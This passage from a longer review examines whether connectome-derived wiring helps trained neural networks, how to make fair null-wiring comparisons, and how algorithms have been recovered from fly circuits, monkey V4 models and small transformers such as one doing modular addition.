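In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the Lappalainen model to detect which way an edge was moving. His first comparison started the real wiring and a random graph with the same values, taken from a model already trained on the real wiring. After five more training steps, the loss (a measure of error) was 0.514 for the real wiring and 0.698 for the random graph. The units in the real wiring were also about a third as active, which would help where saving energy matters.

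Dhiman then started both networks from the same random values. The gap in loss shrank to a negligible 0.002, in the random graph's favor. The real wiring was still slightly less active, but this difference disappeared when he replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving rewiring. Five rewired networks, each trained from three random starts, had an average loss of 0.517, against 0.516 for the real wiring.

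Dhiman compared the networks after only 5 and 10 training steps, so the result is very little evidence of what they could eventually learn. Their task was to output two numbers, the cosine and sine of the edge's direction. If the loss averages the squared error over both, as standard software does, a network that always output zeros would have a loss of 0.5. Every network that started from random values was still close to that, so probably none of them had learned the task yet. Liu trained the same model from scratch on a different task, estimating optic flow, and found that it had learned nothing useful even after 20,000 steps.

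The rewiring was also rather mild. Dhiman's program made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at least two-thirds stayed where they were. The experiment explains where the first advantage came from, but it can't show that the real wiring would have no advantage after full training.

Training for longer does not necessarily remove the effect of a biased start. Liu made a version of the model with every connection turned through 180 degrees. This rotated wiring computes the same thing upside down, so it can do the task almost as well as the original if the decoder turns the answer back. With the original decoder, its error rose from 5.25 to 7.01, worse than the 5.77 for always answering "no movement". Liu also shuffled the wiring to destroy its motion filters, and that version's error was 5.74, so the inherited values penalised the rotated wiring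 more than the shuffled one.

Liu then trained each wiring for another 20,000 steps from the inherited values. The mirrored wiring's error fell to 5.60, still higher than the shuffled wiring's 5.47, even though a solution with an error of about 5.36 was known to exist. Training every network further from the real wiring's solution is therefore not a neutral test. Liu did not train the scrambled networks from scratch, so the main question is still open for this model.

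### A controller that beat its rewired version

Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained their networks for much longer and reported an advantage for the real wiring in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Their controller, FlyGM, has a unit for each neuron in FlyWire's map. Each unit holds 32 numbers, which it updates from the states of the neurons that connect to it. It also has its own trainable numbers, which represent unmeasured properties such as excitability. An encoder compresses 1,253 sensor readings into input for the sensory neurons, and a decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. The researchers first trained the controller to imitate an existing one, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

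A trained encoder and decoder could produce realistic walking from the wrong brain, as they did in the sphinx, so the walking is weak evidence that the wiring produces it. The comparison with other wirings is more informative because every network went through the same training. Jin and colleagues measured how many degrees the fly's orientation was from its target.

| Task | Real wiring, with strengths and signs | Real wiring, all connections equal | Degree-preserving rewiring, all connections equal | Conventional network |
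|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 2 cm/s | 4.96 | 4.91 | 7.84 | 6.76 |
| Straight, 3 cm/s | 5.57 | 5.90 | 7.77 | 7.18 |
| Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | 6.36 | 6.93 | 9.72 | 8.85 |
| Sharp turn, 3 cm/s | 8.29 | 11.00 | 13.55 | 13.90 |

The random graph did worse still, with an error of 125 degrees on the sharp turn. In their main results, Jin and colleagues compare the rewired network with the first column, but that model used synapse counts and signs, while every connection in the rewired network had the same strength. The second column gives a fairer comparison. There, the advantage on the sharp turn falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6, though most of the advantage on the easier tasks remains.

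It is also unclear whether the strengths and signs helped because they were biologically accurate. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas FlyWire treats it as inhibitory. This choice strongly affected Shiu's simulation. If FlyWire is right, many of FlyGM's signs are wrong, yet including them still improved its turning. Liu describes a related problem in a study of human connectomes by Bertamini and colleagues, where between 28% and 75% of the adult wiring's apparent advantage came from how strengths were assigned to connections rather than from which regions were connected.

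The remaining advantage over the rewired network is the best evidence here that a whole-brain map can help a controller learn, but it doesn't show which feature of the map helps. Degree-preserving rewiring mixes the left side of the brain with the right, and vision with touch. The benefit might therefore come from keeping these separate, which an engineer could do without a connectome. Rewiring only between neighbouring neurons would help test this.

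FlyGM's win over the conventional network is less impressive than it looks, because the controller FlyGM learned to imitate was itself a conventional network of the same size, with four layers of 512 units. The difference therefore probably reflects how well each network learned under this training scheme, not what a conventional network can do. FlyGM also needs more computation per step and more memory.

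### Tuning until the model works

Even with a good null wiring and a fair start, modellers have to choose the values that the connectome leaves out. Liu compares three ways of choosing them.

In *shared tuning*, the modeller adjusts the values until the real wiring works and then gives the same values to the null wiring. Liu describes this as current practice. It tests whether values chosen for one wiring also suit another. In *separate tuning*, each wiring gets the values that suit it best, so the comparison shows which wiring can do better. *Data-limited tuning* does the same but allows only values consistent with measurements from animals. A biologist needs this last version because the values that work best in a model may not occur in real flies.

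Shared tuning favours the real wiring even when the wiring makes no difference. The reason is the same as when a teacher picks the students who did best on one test and finds that they do less well on the next. Some of them were lucky the first time. If both wirings are equally good on average and their scores follow a bell curve, the false advantage is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is how much the scores vary from one set of values to another (their standard deviation), ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ depends on how selective the modeller is.

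Suppose that σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5, and the modeller keeps only the values at which the real wiring scores at least one standard deviation above its average, which is about 16% of them. Then λ is about 1.525, and the real wiring scores 0.152 above its average. Because ρ is 0.5, the null wiring scores only half as far above its own average, or 0.076. The real wiring therefore seems better by 0.076, though neither is better. If the modeller kept the best half of the values instead, λ would be 0.80 and the false advantage would fall to 0.04.

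Liu checked this with placebo comparisons, labelling one scrambled wiring "real" and comparing it with another scrambled in the same way. The wiring labelled "real" did better on average in all six sets of comparisons. This false advantage was only about 0.016 in the model of the fly's memory centre, but it reached 0.18 in the model of its head-direction circuit, where far fewer values worked. The real head-direction circuit's measured advantage over that type of scrambling was 0.42, so nearly half of it may have come from the method.

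### Claims that survive, and one that reverses

Liu applied these methods to the two circuits. The memory model is the one from the previous section, and its score is the share of smells it still classifies correctly as good or bad at the end, so guessing gives 0.5. The head-direction model has 155 neurons and has to keep track of which way the fly is facing after the lights go out. A perfect memory of the direction scores 1. The table shows how much better the real wiring did than each null wiring.

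| What the null wiring scrambled | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Layout of the head-direction circuit | +0.72 | about +0.6 | not available |
| Kenyon cells' outputs, across subtypes | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kenyon cells' outputs, within each subtype | +0.02 | +0.00 | +0.04 |

Keeping reward and punishment signals apart helped under every method. Among the values at which the real wiring learned well, it clearly beat the version with mixed signals 88% of the time and never clearly lost. The layout of the head-direction circuit matters too. The real circuit held a direction in the dark with 42% of the 400 sets of values that Liu tried, while fully rewired circuits held one with none of them. Limiting the rewiring to swaps between neighbouring neurons did not make the rewired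 circuits work. However, Liu varied only a few values for the whole circuit, and cites work by Yad and Nabila in which shuffled circuits could hold a direction once each neuron had its own trained gain.

Shuffling the connections that bring smells to the Kenyon cells had no clear effect with 99% of the values, so an engineer copying this circuit for this task could probably connect its inputs at random. The wiring of these inputs may matter for other tasks, since Liu cites evidence that it affects how flies group food odours.

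The claim that reverses is about the connections from Kenyon cells to their readout neurons. In this model, the outputs of the α′β′ subtype are less useful than average, so the real wiring does worse as α′β′ cells make up more of the active cells. A null wiring that mixes the subtypes' outputs is hardly affected. Tuning the model until it learns leads to parameter values at which few α′β′ cells are active, and at those values the real wiring outperforms the null wiring.

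Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so their share of the active cells should exceed their 18% share of all Kenyon cells. When Liu allowed only values that met this condition, the 0.09 advantage became a 0.09 disadvantage. Separate tuning, the usual remedy in machine learning, had not revealed the problem. Liu then wrote down predictions and repeated the test with new values and new scrambled wirings, finding an advantage of 0.12 with shared tuning and a disadvantage of 0.07 with data-limited tuning.

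The comparison can't settle whether this part of the wiring helps a fly learn, or whether the fly would learn better with it scrambled, until a model can learn at the α′β′ share that imaging suggests. At that share, the model with the real wiring scored 0.51, barely better than guessing, and learned adequately with only 1 of 120 sets of values, while the two kinds of scrambled wiring did so with 34% and 28% of them. Liu suggests that the model may need inhibition that differs between the subtypes, or that the measured share may not apply to this task.

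### The checks a sound claim must pass

All of this evidence is recent, and some of it may not hold up. The papers by Dhiman, Jin and colleagues, and Liu are unreviewed preprints. Liu worked alone, and no third party registered the predictions in advance. The sphinx has public reviews that its authors have not yet answered. Eon announced its fly without a paper or code.

The methods for a fair comparison are less controversial, and most need only more simulation. Researchers should choose a null wiring that changes the feature they are making a claim about and as little else as possible, then check that the scrambling moved most of the connections it was meant to move. Both wirings should have the same inputs, outputs and amount of training, and a starting point that favours neither. Researchers should search for good parameter values separately for each wiring. The result should hold across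 a wide range of plausible parameter values and be clearly larger than the advantage in a placebo comparison, which takes little extra work once the scrambled wirings exist.

To support a claim about the animal, a model must also still perform the task when its values match the available measurements, which Liu's memory model does not. It should predict what happens inside the animal too. One of the eLife reviewers asked how Brunton's group would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's. They could not have told from its walk, but they could have silenced a particular neuron in the model and in living flies and checked whether the same behaviour changed, as Shiu and colleagues did with the feeding circuit. The Carboncopies Foundation would also ask whether the model's internal compass behaves like a living fly's.

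An engineer who only wants a better controller can ignore the biological measurements and rely on separate tuning. By that standard, the real outputs of the Kenyon cells had an advantage of 0.09 in Liu's model, whether or not the same is true in the fly. But the engineer should test a simple hand-designed network that has the one feature thought to matter, such as separate signals for reward and punishment, in addition to making the usual comparison with a conventional network.

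## Finding the algorithm in a biological circuit

An engineer could run the fly brain simulation by Shiu and colleagues without learning anything that would help with a different machine. To reuse a circuit, the engineer needs its algorithm, described well enough for someone who has never seen the wiring to program it. Because different steps can produce the same behaviour, the description should also predict what will go wrong when someone disrupts a step. Biologists have come closest to this with the fly's motion-detection circuit, which does a calculation small enough to follow by hand.

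### Two proposals for detecting motion

A single light sensor can't detect which way a spot is moving, because the light on it rises and falls the same way in either direction. A motion detector has to compare signals from at least two neighbouring sensors over time. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) explains that adding the two signals would not be enough, since the total is the same whichever sensor the spot reaches first.

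Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published a solution in 1956, after watching a tethered beetle walk on a ball. Their detector delays the signal from one sensor and multiplies it by the undelayed signal from a neighbouring sensor. In 1965, Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed another to explain recordings from the rabbit's retina. In their version, the delayed signal blocks the undelayed one.

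Suppose sensor A is just to the left of sensor B and a spot takes one time step to move from A to B. Each sensor gives 1 while the spot is on it and 0 otherwise, and the delay lasts one step. To detect rightward movement, the multiplying detector multiplies A's delayed signal by B's current signal. The veto detector passes on A's current signal unless B's delayed signal blocks it.

| Spot moves | Step | A | B | Delayed A | Delayed B | Multiplying detector | Veto detector |
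|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each detector responds once when the spot moves right and not when it moves left. The full Hassenstein–Reichardt detector also contains a mirror-image unit, delayed B × A, and subtracts its output, so it gives +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward. Its response is strongest at the speed that matches the delay and weaker at faster or slower speeds, so it can't measure speed on its own.

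Flies' reactions to moving patterns, and even to optical illusions, agreed closely with the Hassenstein–Reichardt model, but this did not rule out a veto. *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (Haag, Arenz and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of detectors that multiplied signals, vetoed them or did both. All three gave much the same output once the mirror-image signal had been subtracted.

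An experimenter can tell which operation a cell performs by flashing spots one at a time and comparing the cell's response to a sequence with the sum of its responses to the separate flashes. The multiplying detector doesn't respond to a flash on A alone or on B alone, but responds to A followed by B, so its response to the rightward sequence is larger than the sum. The veto detector responds to a flash on A alone but not to B followed by A, so its response to the leftward sequence is smaller than the sum.

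### What silencing, recordings and wiring showed

Biologists first had to find the cells that do the calculation. When they silenced the T4 and T5 cells, the large neurons that receive their signals stopped responding to motion, and the flies no longer turned to follow moving scenery. Silencing T4 alone removed the responses to moving bright edges, and silencing T5 alone removed those to dark edges. These experiments showed where the calculation happens but not how, because silencing the cells would remove motion vision whatever method they used to detect it.

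Haag's group then ran the flash test on T4 cells that respond most to upward movement, using a telescope to light single points of the eye's sampling grid. When the flashes moved upwards, the cells responded more strongly than the sum of their responses to separate flashes. When the flashes moved downwards, they responded more weakly than that sum. The T4 cells used both mechanisms, with amplification at the bottom of each cell's receptive field, where an upward-moving spot enters, and suppression at the top. With very wide bars, single flashes produced almost no response, so there was nothing to suppress and only the amplification showed. Tests with wide bars alone could therefore easily suggest that T4 cells only multiply their inputs.

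To account for both effects, Haag and colleagues proposed a detector with three inputs in a row:

response = (delayed A × B) / delayed C

Movement in the preferred direction passes A, then B, then C. Dividing by C is a gradual veto. In the simulation, the detector with both operations hardly responded to movement in the wrong direction. Removing either operation made it respond almost as strongly to the wrong direction as to the preferred one.

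The connectome has a matching layout. The dendrite of a T4 cell that prefers rightward movement receives input from Mi9 cells in the column on its left, Mi1 and Tm3 cells in the central column, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 cells in the column on its right. For a T4 cell that prefers leftward movement, the order is reversed. Recordings showed that Mi9 and Mi4 respond slowly and the central cells respond quickly, so the slow cells can supply the delays. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* described this match and noted that researchers still had to test it by blocking each type of input cell.

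Mi9's wiring seemed to contradict the three-input detector, because Mi9 is in the position of the amplifying input, A, but inhibits T4.

### How a cell multiplies

Mi9 is active in the dark and falls silent when light reaches its part of the eye. While active, it opens channels in T4's membrane that let other inputs leak away. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction silences Mi9, which closes these channels just as excitation arrives from the central column.

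A simplified cell shows why this resembles multiplication. If its excitatory and inhibitory channels have conductances e and i, relative to the cell's ordinary leak, its voltage settles about 60·e / (1 + i + e) millivolts above rest. With inhibition on (i = 1), adding excitation of e = 1 raises the voltage by 20 millivolts. Removing the inhibition without adding excitation leaves the voltage unchanged. Doing both raises it by 30 millivolts, more than the sum of the separate effects.

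Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, measured this effect in living flies. When a bright edge moved in a T4 cell's preferred direction, the cell's electrical resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage peaked. The resistance did not rise when the edge was dark or moved the other way. They also suppressed the gene for the receptor through which Mi9 inhibits T4. Normally, T4's response falls to 73% of its maximum when an edge moves 60 degrees away from the preferred direction. With the gene suppressed, it fell only to 90%, close to the prediction of a model without Mi9.

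Flies without the receptor in T4 and T5 turned too far in response to moving bright edges, but not dark ones, and had trouble keeping a dark bar in front of them as they walked. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the experiment disturbed one step and produced a specific error in both the cells and the animal. But the cells still preferred one direction of motion, so Mi9 sharpens a preference that other inputs can produce.

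Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much each input matters. In the connectome-based model by Lappalainen and colleagues, T4's preference comes mainly from the timing of inhibition from Mi4, which is closer to the veto. T4 cells with the same preference also excite one another in that model. Amplification in T5 is harder to explain because T5 has no equivalent of Mi9, and nearly all its inputs are excitatory. Two excitatory inputs to a passive membrane produce less than the sum of their separate effects, so T5 probably relies on some other property of its membrane to amplify. If so, T4 and T5 carry out much the same algorithm through different biophysical mechanisms, and an engineer copying the algorithm can ignore the difference.

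The fly also performs the subtraction from the 1956 model, but without a separate mirror-image unit. Cells called LPi take the output of T4 and T5 cells that prefer one direction and use it to inhibit the large neurons that prefer the opposite one. When researchers silenced LPi cells, the large neurons lost their negative response to motion opposite their preferred direction but kept their positive response to motion in the preferred direction.

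Anyone could now program a fly's motion detector from its published description. The program would separate brightening from darkening, delay the two outer of three input signals, combine them with the central one by multiplication and division, and subtract the response to the opposite direction. It is harder to judge what such a program might leave out. The Max Planck Institute's *Mechanisms of Direction Selectivity* lists as an open question why the motion-detecting cells T4 and T5 receive input from so many types of cell when the algorithm needs only three. Many of these input cells also adjust their sensitivity to suit the scene's contrast, so a detector with three fixed inputs might work in the laboratory but do badly outdoors.

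### A ring that remembers a heading

The fly's head-direction circuit, the ring of neurons described earlier, has to store a quantity as well as compute one. A patch of activity, or bump, moves around the ring to mark the direction the fly is facing. The circuit has to hold the bump in place when the fly is still, even in the dark, and move it by the right amount when the fly turns.

In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain head-direction cells in rats worked out how a ring of neurons could do this. Neurons with similar headings excite one another, directly or through other cells, and inhibit those with opposite headings. The bump of activity therefore sustains itself and suppresses any other bump.

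In the simplest mathematical version, N units are spaced evenly round the ring, with N at least 3. Unit i stands for the direction θᵢ, and the connection from unit j to unit i has the weight (2/N)·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Suppose the ring holds a bump centred on the heading φ, so that unit j is cos(θⱼ − φ) above or below its average activity. The input to unit i is then

Σⱼ (2/N)·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)·cos(θⱼ − φ) = cos(θᵢ − φ)

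This is the same bump in the same place. The result holds for every φ, so the ring can store any heading. But the bump would grow at every step if the weights were slightly too strong, and fade if they were slightly too weak. A working circuit also needs a limit on its activity to keep the bump at a steady size.

To move the bump, the circuit uses two further sets of neurons. Both copy the bump, but one sends it back displaced by an angle δ clockwise and the other by δ anticlockwise. When the fly is still, the two sets are equally active and their pulls cancel. When it turns, one becomes more active. If g₁ and g₂ are the strengths of the two sets and the ring takes its next state entirely from them, the bump moves by the angle whose tangent is

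(g₁ − g₂) / (g₁ + g₂) × tan δ

For example, if δ is 45 degrees and the strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, the bump moves about 11 degrees per step. The ring repeats this step, adding up the fly's turns to get its heading.

Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported in 2015 that flies have such a bump of activity in a ring-shaped part of the brain, and that it follows the animal's turns in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to start activity elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared and the new one persisted, as the theory predicts if the two compete. Other researchers found the displaced neurons, and when they stimulated some of them, the bump moved as expected.

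The connectome then showed how real neurons are arranged to do this. The shifting neurons on the two sides of the brain connect back to the ring with offsets in opposite directions. Inhibitory Δ7 cells connect around the ring in a roughly cosine-shaped pattern. Duan, Dong and Fiete derived the bump from the measured connections. Because those connections are uneven, the derivation is stronger evidence than the brain's resemblance to an ideal ring.

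That unevenness matters because the fly's ring is small. Theorists had generally assumed that storing a continuous quantity accurately takes many neurons, since in a small ring the bump should drift towards a few favoured headings. Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed in 2024 that very small rings can hold any heading if their weights are tuned precisely, but that this makes them sensitive to noise and tuning errors. That sensitivity may help explain why small differences between reconstructions of the circuit can break a trained model of it.

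The algorithm is complete enough to program, but it has little use on an ordinary computer, where a programmer can store the heading as one number and add each turn to it. The ring is more useful for hardware made of neuron-like parts, where no part stores an exact number, and as a pattern to look for in trained networks that track a direction.

### Shrinking a model of the monkey's visual cortex

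For most of the mammalian cortex, nobody has a proposal as precise as delay-and-multiply. One alternative is to train a network to predict a neuron's responses, make the network as small as possible and then work out how it makes its predictions. Cowley, Stan and colleagues did this in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) for V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system whose neurons respond to edges, curves, colours and textures. They reduced a model of 60 million parameters to models of about 12,000 each, 5,000 times fewer, with comparable accuracy.

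*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the experiments in more detail. The researchers recorded about 50 neurons per session while monkeys looked at about 2,000 pictures, and trained the large model on 44 sessions. For some sessions, they chose the pictures for which predictions from different parts of the model differed most, because the neurons' responses to those pictures would improve the model most. They then compared how much of the neurons' responses each model explained, after correcting for noise.

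| Model | Share of the variation in responses explained (median) |
|---|---|
| Standard object-recognition network (ResNet50) | 0.45 |
| Large model trained on V4 recordings | 0.60 |
| Compact models | 0.55 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |

The last row shows why the researchers needed the large model even though they planned to discard it. A small network trained directly on the recordings fitted the noise in them, so Cowley's team had the large model predict responses to 12 million pictures and trained the small network on those predictions, a technique called distillation. They then removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the rest. A typical compact model had about 160 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

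Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* gives the reduction as about 1,000 times instead of 5,000. Both figures compare a model of one neuron with a large model that covered every neuron recorded. The team built compact models for a little over 200 neurons, and together these would need about 2.5 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the number in the large model.

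Because good predictions can come from the wrong features, the team also tested the compact models on the monkeys. For each model, they searched 500,000 pictures for the ones it predicted would excite its neuron most. In later sessions, these pictures drove the real neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as random ones. The team then altered photographs so slightly that people would barely notice, and the neurons' responses rose or fell as the models had predicted. However, the models overestimated the effect of synthetic images, which excited the neurons no more than the best photographs.

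The early layers of the compact models had many filters, which were similar across models. The number of filters dropped sharply at the fourth layer, where each model becomes specialised. The researchers call this drop consolidation. One shared set of simple filters can therefore serve neurons with very different preferences, as long as each neuron combines them in its own way. A shared model with only ten filters in each of its first three layers did better than ResNet50. Random shared filters did worse than trained ones.

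The team examined in detail the model of a neuron that responds to small dots. Four of the model's filters responded to the curved corners of a dot and were offset so that their outputs overlapped when the dot was small. Two others responded to long edges and inhibited the result. None of the filters looked like a dot. A tiny dot produced too little activity. A large one had corners too far apart for the four outputs to overlap, and its long edges triggered the inhibition. When the researchers removed the fourth-layer filter that combines these signals, the model no longer distinguished dots by size.

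A programmer could build a dot detector from that description, but the algorithm was found in a model of a neuron, and the monkey's neuron may work differently. Cowley and colleagues describe the algorithm as a hypothesis to test. If it is correct, a dot-selective V4 neuron should receive excitation from corner detectors and inhibition from detectors of large edges, and anatomists could look for those connections. An easier first check would be to fit several compact models to the same neuron from different starting points and see whether they all use corners.

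### Mouse models and a wiring rule

In mice, researchers can compare such models with a map of the same animal's wiring. They often call a model trained on recordings a "digital twin". In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues used one to design the image that should most excite each neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex, then showed the images to the mice. The images excited the neurons as intended, and many looked more complicated than the striped patches that textbooks give as the ideal stimulus for this area.

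The 2025 mouse model mentioned earlier, which Wang describes as closely tied to the data from the cubic millimetre, was trained only on neural activity. What it learned about each neuron's responses could also be used to predict anatomical features, including the neuron's cell type. This means that what the model learned has some relation to the anatomy, but the steps of the mouse's own computation are still unknown.

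The algorithm in a biological circuit may have only a few steps. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that networks with only four convolutional layers predicted the mouse's visual cortex as well as much deeper networks, or better. A shallow model is therefore a good place to start looking for the algorithm, since the extra layers of a deep one add steps without improving the predictions.

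Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) combined a digital twin with the wiring map to look for a rule about which neurons connect. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, both within and between areas, including through connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones. They used the twin to separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Only similarity in what neurons respond to predicted connections beyond those expected from how close their axons and dendrites came to each other.

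They also found that the neurons receiving input from one cell resembled one another more than this pairwise rule implies. Networks trained on a simple classification task developed both patterns on their own, and removing connections between similar units harmed those networks more than removing random ones, which suggests that the rule is useful. But many different algorithms could run on wiring that follows it. An engineer could use the rule to choose a network's starting connections, but would still have to train the network.

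Other models of cortex start with a suspected mechanism and check that it can produce the behaviour. Wang describes a network trained on a card-sorting task in which the rule, matching by shape or by colour, changes without warning. The network has three types of inhibitory cell, one of which can switch off another. One part of the network stores the current rule and uses these cells to let through information about colour and block shape, or the reverse. When one inhibitory type was switched off, the network's choices were no better than chance. The result shows that this mechanism can support rule switching, but not that mice or people switch rules this way.

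### Could the same methods explain a computer chip?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in several home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. They treated running the opening of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour. They had the complete wiring and could record every transistor without noise.

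They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is part of some general-purpose component, such as an adder, that the game happens to use at that point, though a neuroscientist who found it might say that it was for Donkey Kong.

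The other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the picture on the screen, as a visual neuron's would, though these transistors had no direct part in producing the picture. The average activity of regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. A method that finds shared patterns of activity picked out some real signals, including the chip's clock. Jonas and Kording concluded that such analyses find structure in the data but don't explain how the chip processes information, and that more data alone would not fix this.

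An obvious objection is that brains differ greatly from microprocessors, as Jonas and Kording accepted. Neurons come in many types, and a neuron's type and position are often clues to its function, while the chip's transistors are nearly identical. But if a method fails with perfect data on a few thousand parts, we still need some reason to expect it to succeed on a brain.

The games were also a poor experiment. A physiologist who suspected that the chip could add would give it pairs of numbers and vary them one at a time. The test was hard on neuroscience in this respect, since the field at its best uses stimuli designed to distinguish between particular explanations. Others have criticised removing one part at a time. Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag (2022) removed units, singly and in combination, from a small artificial network that played an arcade game. Single removals gave biased estimates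 of each unit's contribution, partly because other units could compensate, and combined removals corrected much of the bias. Combinations are harder to test in animals, since even 30 cell types can be silenced in about a billion ways.

The work on flies supports the objection about the games, but it also shows that Jonas and Kording were right about the limits of removal experiments. Silencing T4 is much like removing the Donkey Kong transistor. It shows that flies need T4 to see bright edges move, but it gives no evidence about multiplication. The flash experiments were more informative because two proposals predicted opposite results. The ring's theorists likewise predicted what should happen to an old bump when a new one appears.

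In both cases, the algorithm was decades older than the wiring map. The map helped researchers match the steps to cells and correct the proposals, for instance by showing three columns of input where each classic proposal had two. The V4 work is the better precedent for circuits that nobody has a theory about, including most of the cortex, because Cowley and colleagues found the corner-detecting steps without having proposed them beforehand. Testing whether the monkey's dot neurons use those steps will require experiments that trace or disturb their inputs.

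## Finding the algorithm in an artificial network

Tracing or disturbing the inputs to a monkey's neuron is slow and difficult. In an artificial network, anyone with the weights can do either in a few lines of code and repeat the run exactly. If complete access is enough to recover an algorithm, that should be easiest to show in these networks. Jonas and Kording's work gives some reason for doubt, because they had complete access to a chip and their analysis still didn't explain how it processed information. But interpretability researchers have better methods than removing one part at a time. They have recovered algorithms from a few small networks in enough detail to program them, and fragments of algorithms from large language models.

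### How researchers take a network apart

Most of the networks in this section are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Layers of ordinary units between the attention layers transform each list separately. The network then scores every possible next token.

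Researchers first look for the parts of the network that matter to the behavior they are studying. They might take two versions of a line of code, one in which a piece of text opens with a double quotation mark and one in which it opens with a single mark. They run the network on the first version, but replace the activity of one part with its activity on the second. If the network now closes the text with a single mark, that part carries the information about which mark to use. This technique, called activation patching, is more informative than ablation because the experimenter can predict a specific wrong answer, not just a failure.

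Single units are often poor parts to work with. Many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, and a concept often spreads across many units. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. To separate them, researchers train a sparse dictionary, which approximates the activity h as

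h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and there are usually many more features than units. Training keeps most of the amounts c at zero for any one input. Someone then looks at the inputs for which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "French" or "bug in code". The dictionary only has to reconstruct the activity, so the network itself may not use those features.

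Researchers next estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They drop the weak links, which leaves a causal graph. They then test the graph by suppressing or swapping a feature and checking whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete example is a small transformer that learned to add modulo the prime number 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

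Nanda and colleagues found that the network had turned each number into a rotation. It places the number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle, and combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score

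cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P.

In a small case with P = 7 and k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network starts with the points (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) represents 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The candidates score as follows.

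| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With P = 113 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could make one of them score highest. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

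The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. The five frequencies use ten patterns of activity in the layer before the output. Without those patterns, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

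The team also tracked how the algorithm developed during training. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor, so tests of behaviour alone would have missed it even when it was nearly finished. Then the network lost its memorised answers and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks do the same task differently. They called the method above the Clock. It requires multiplication, which attention allows. When they fixed the attention so that it only averaged the two inputs, the network learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

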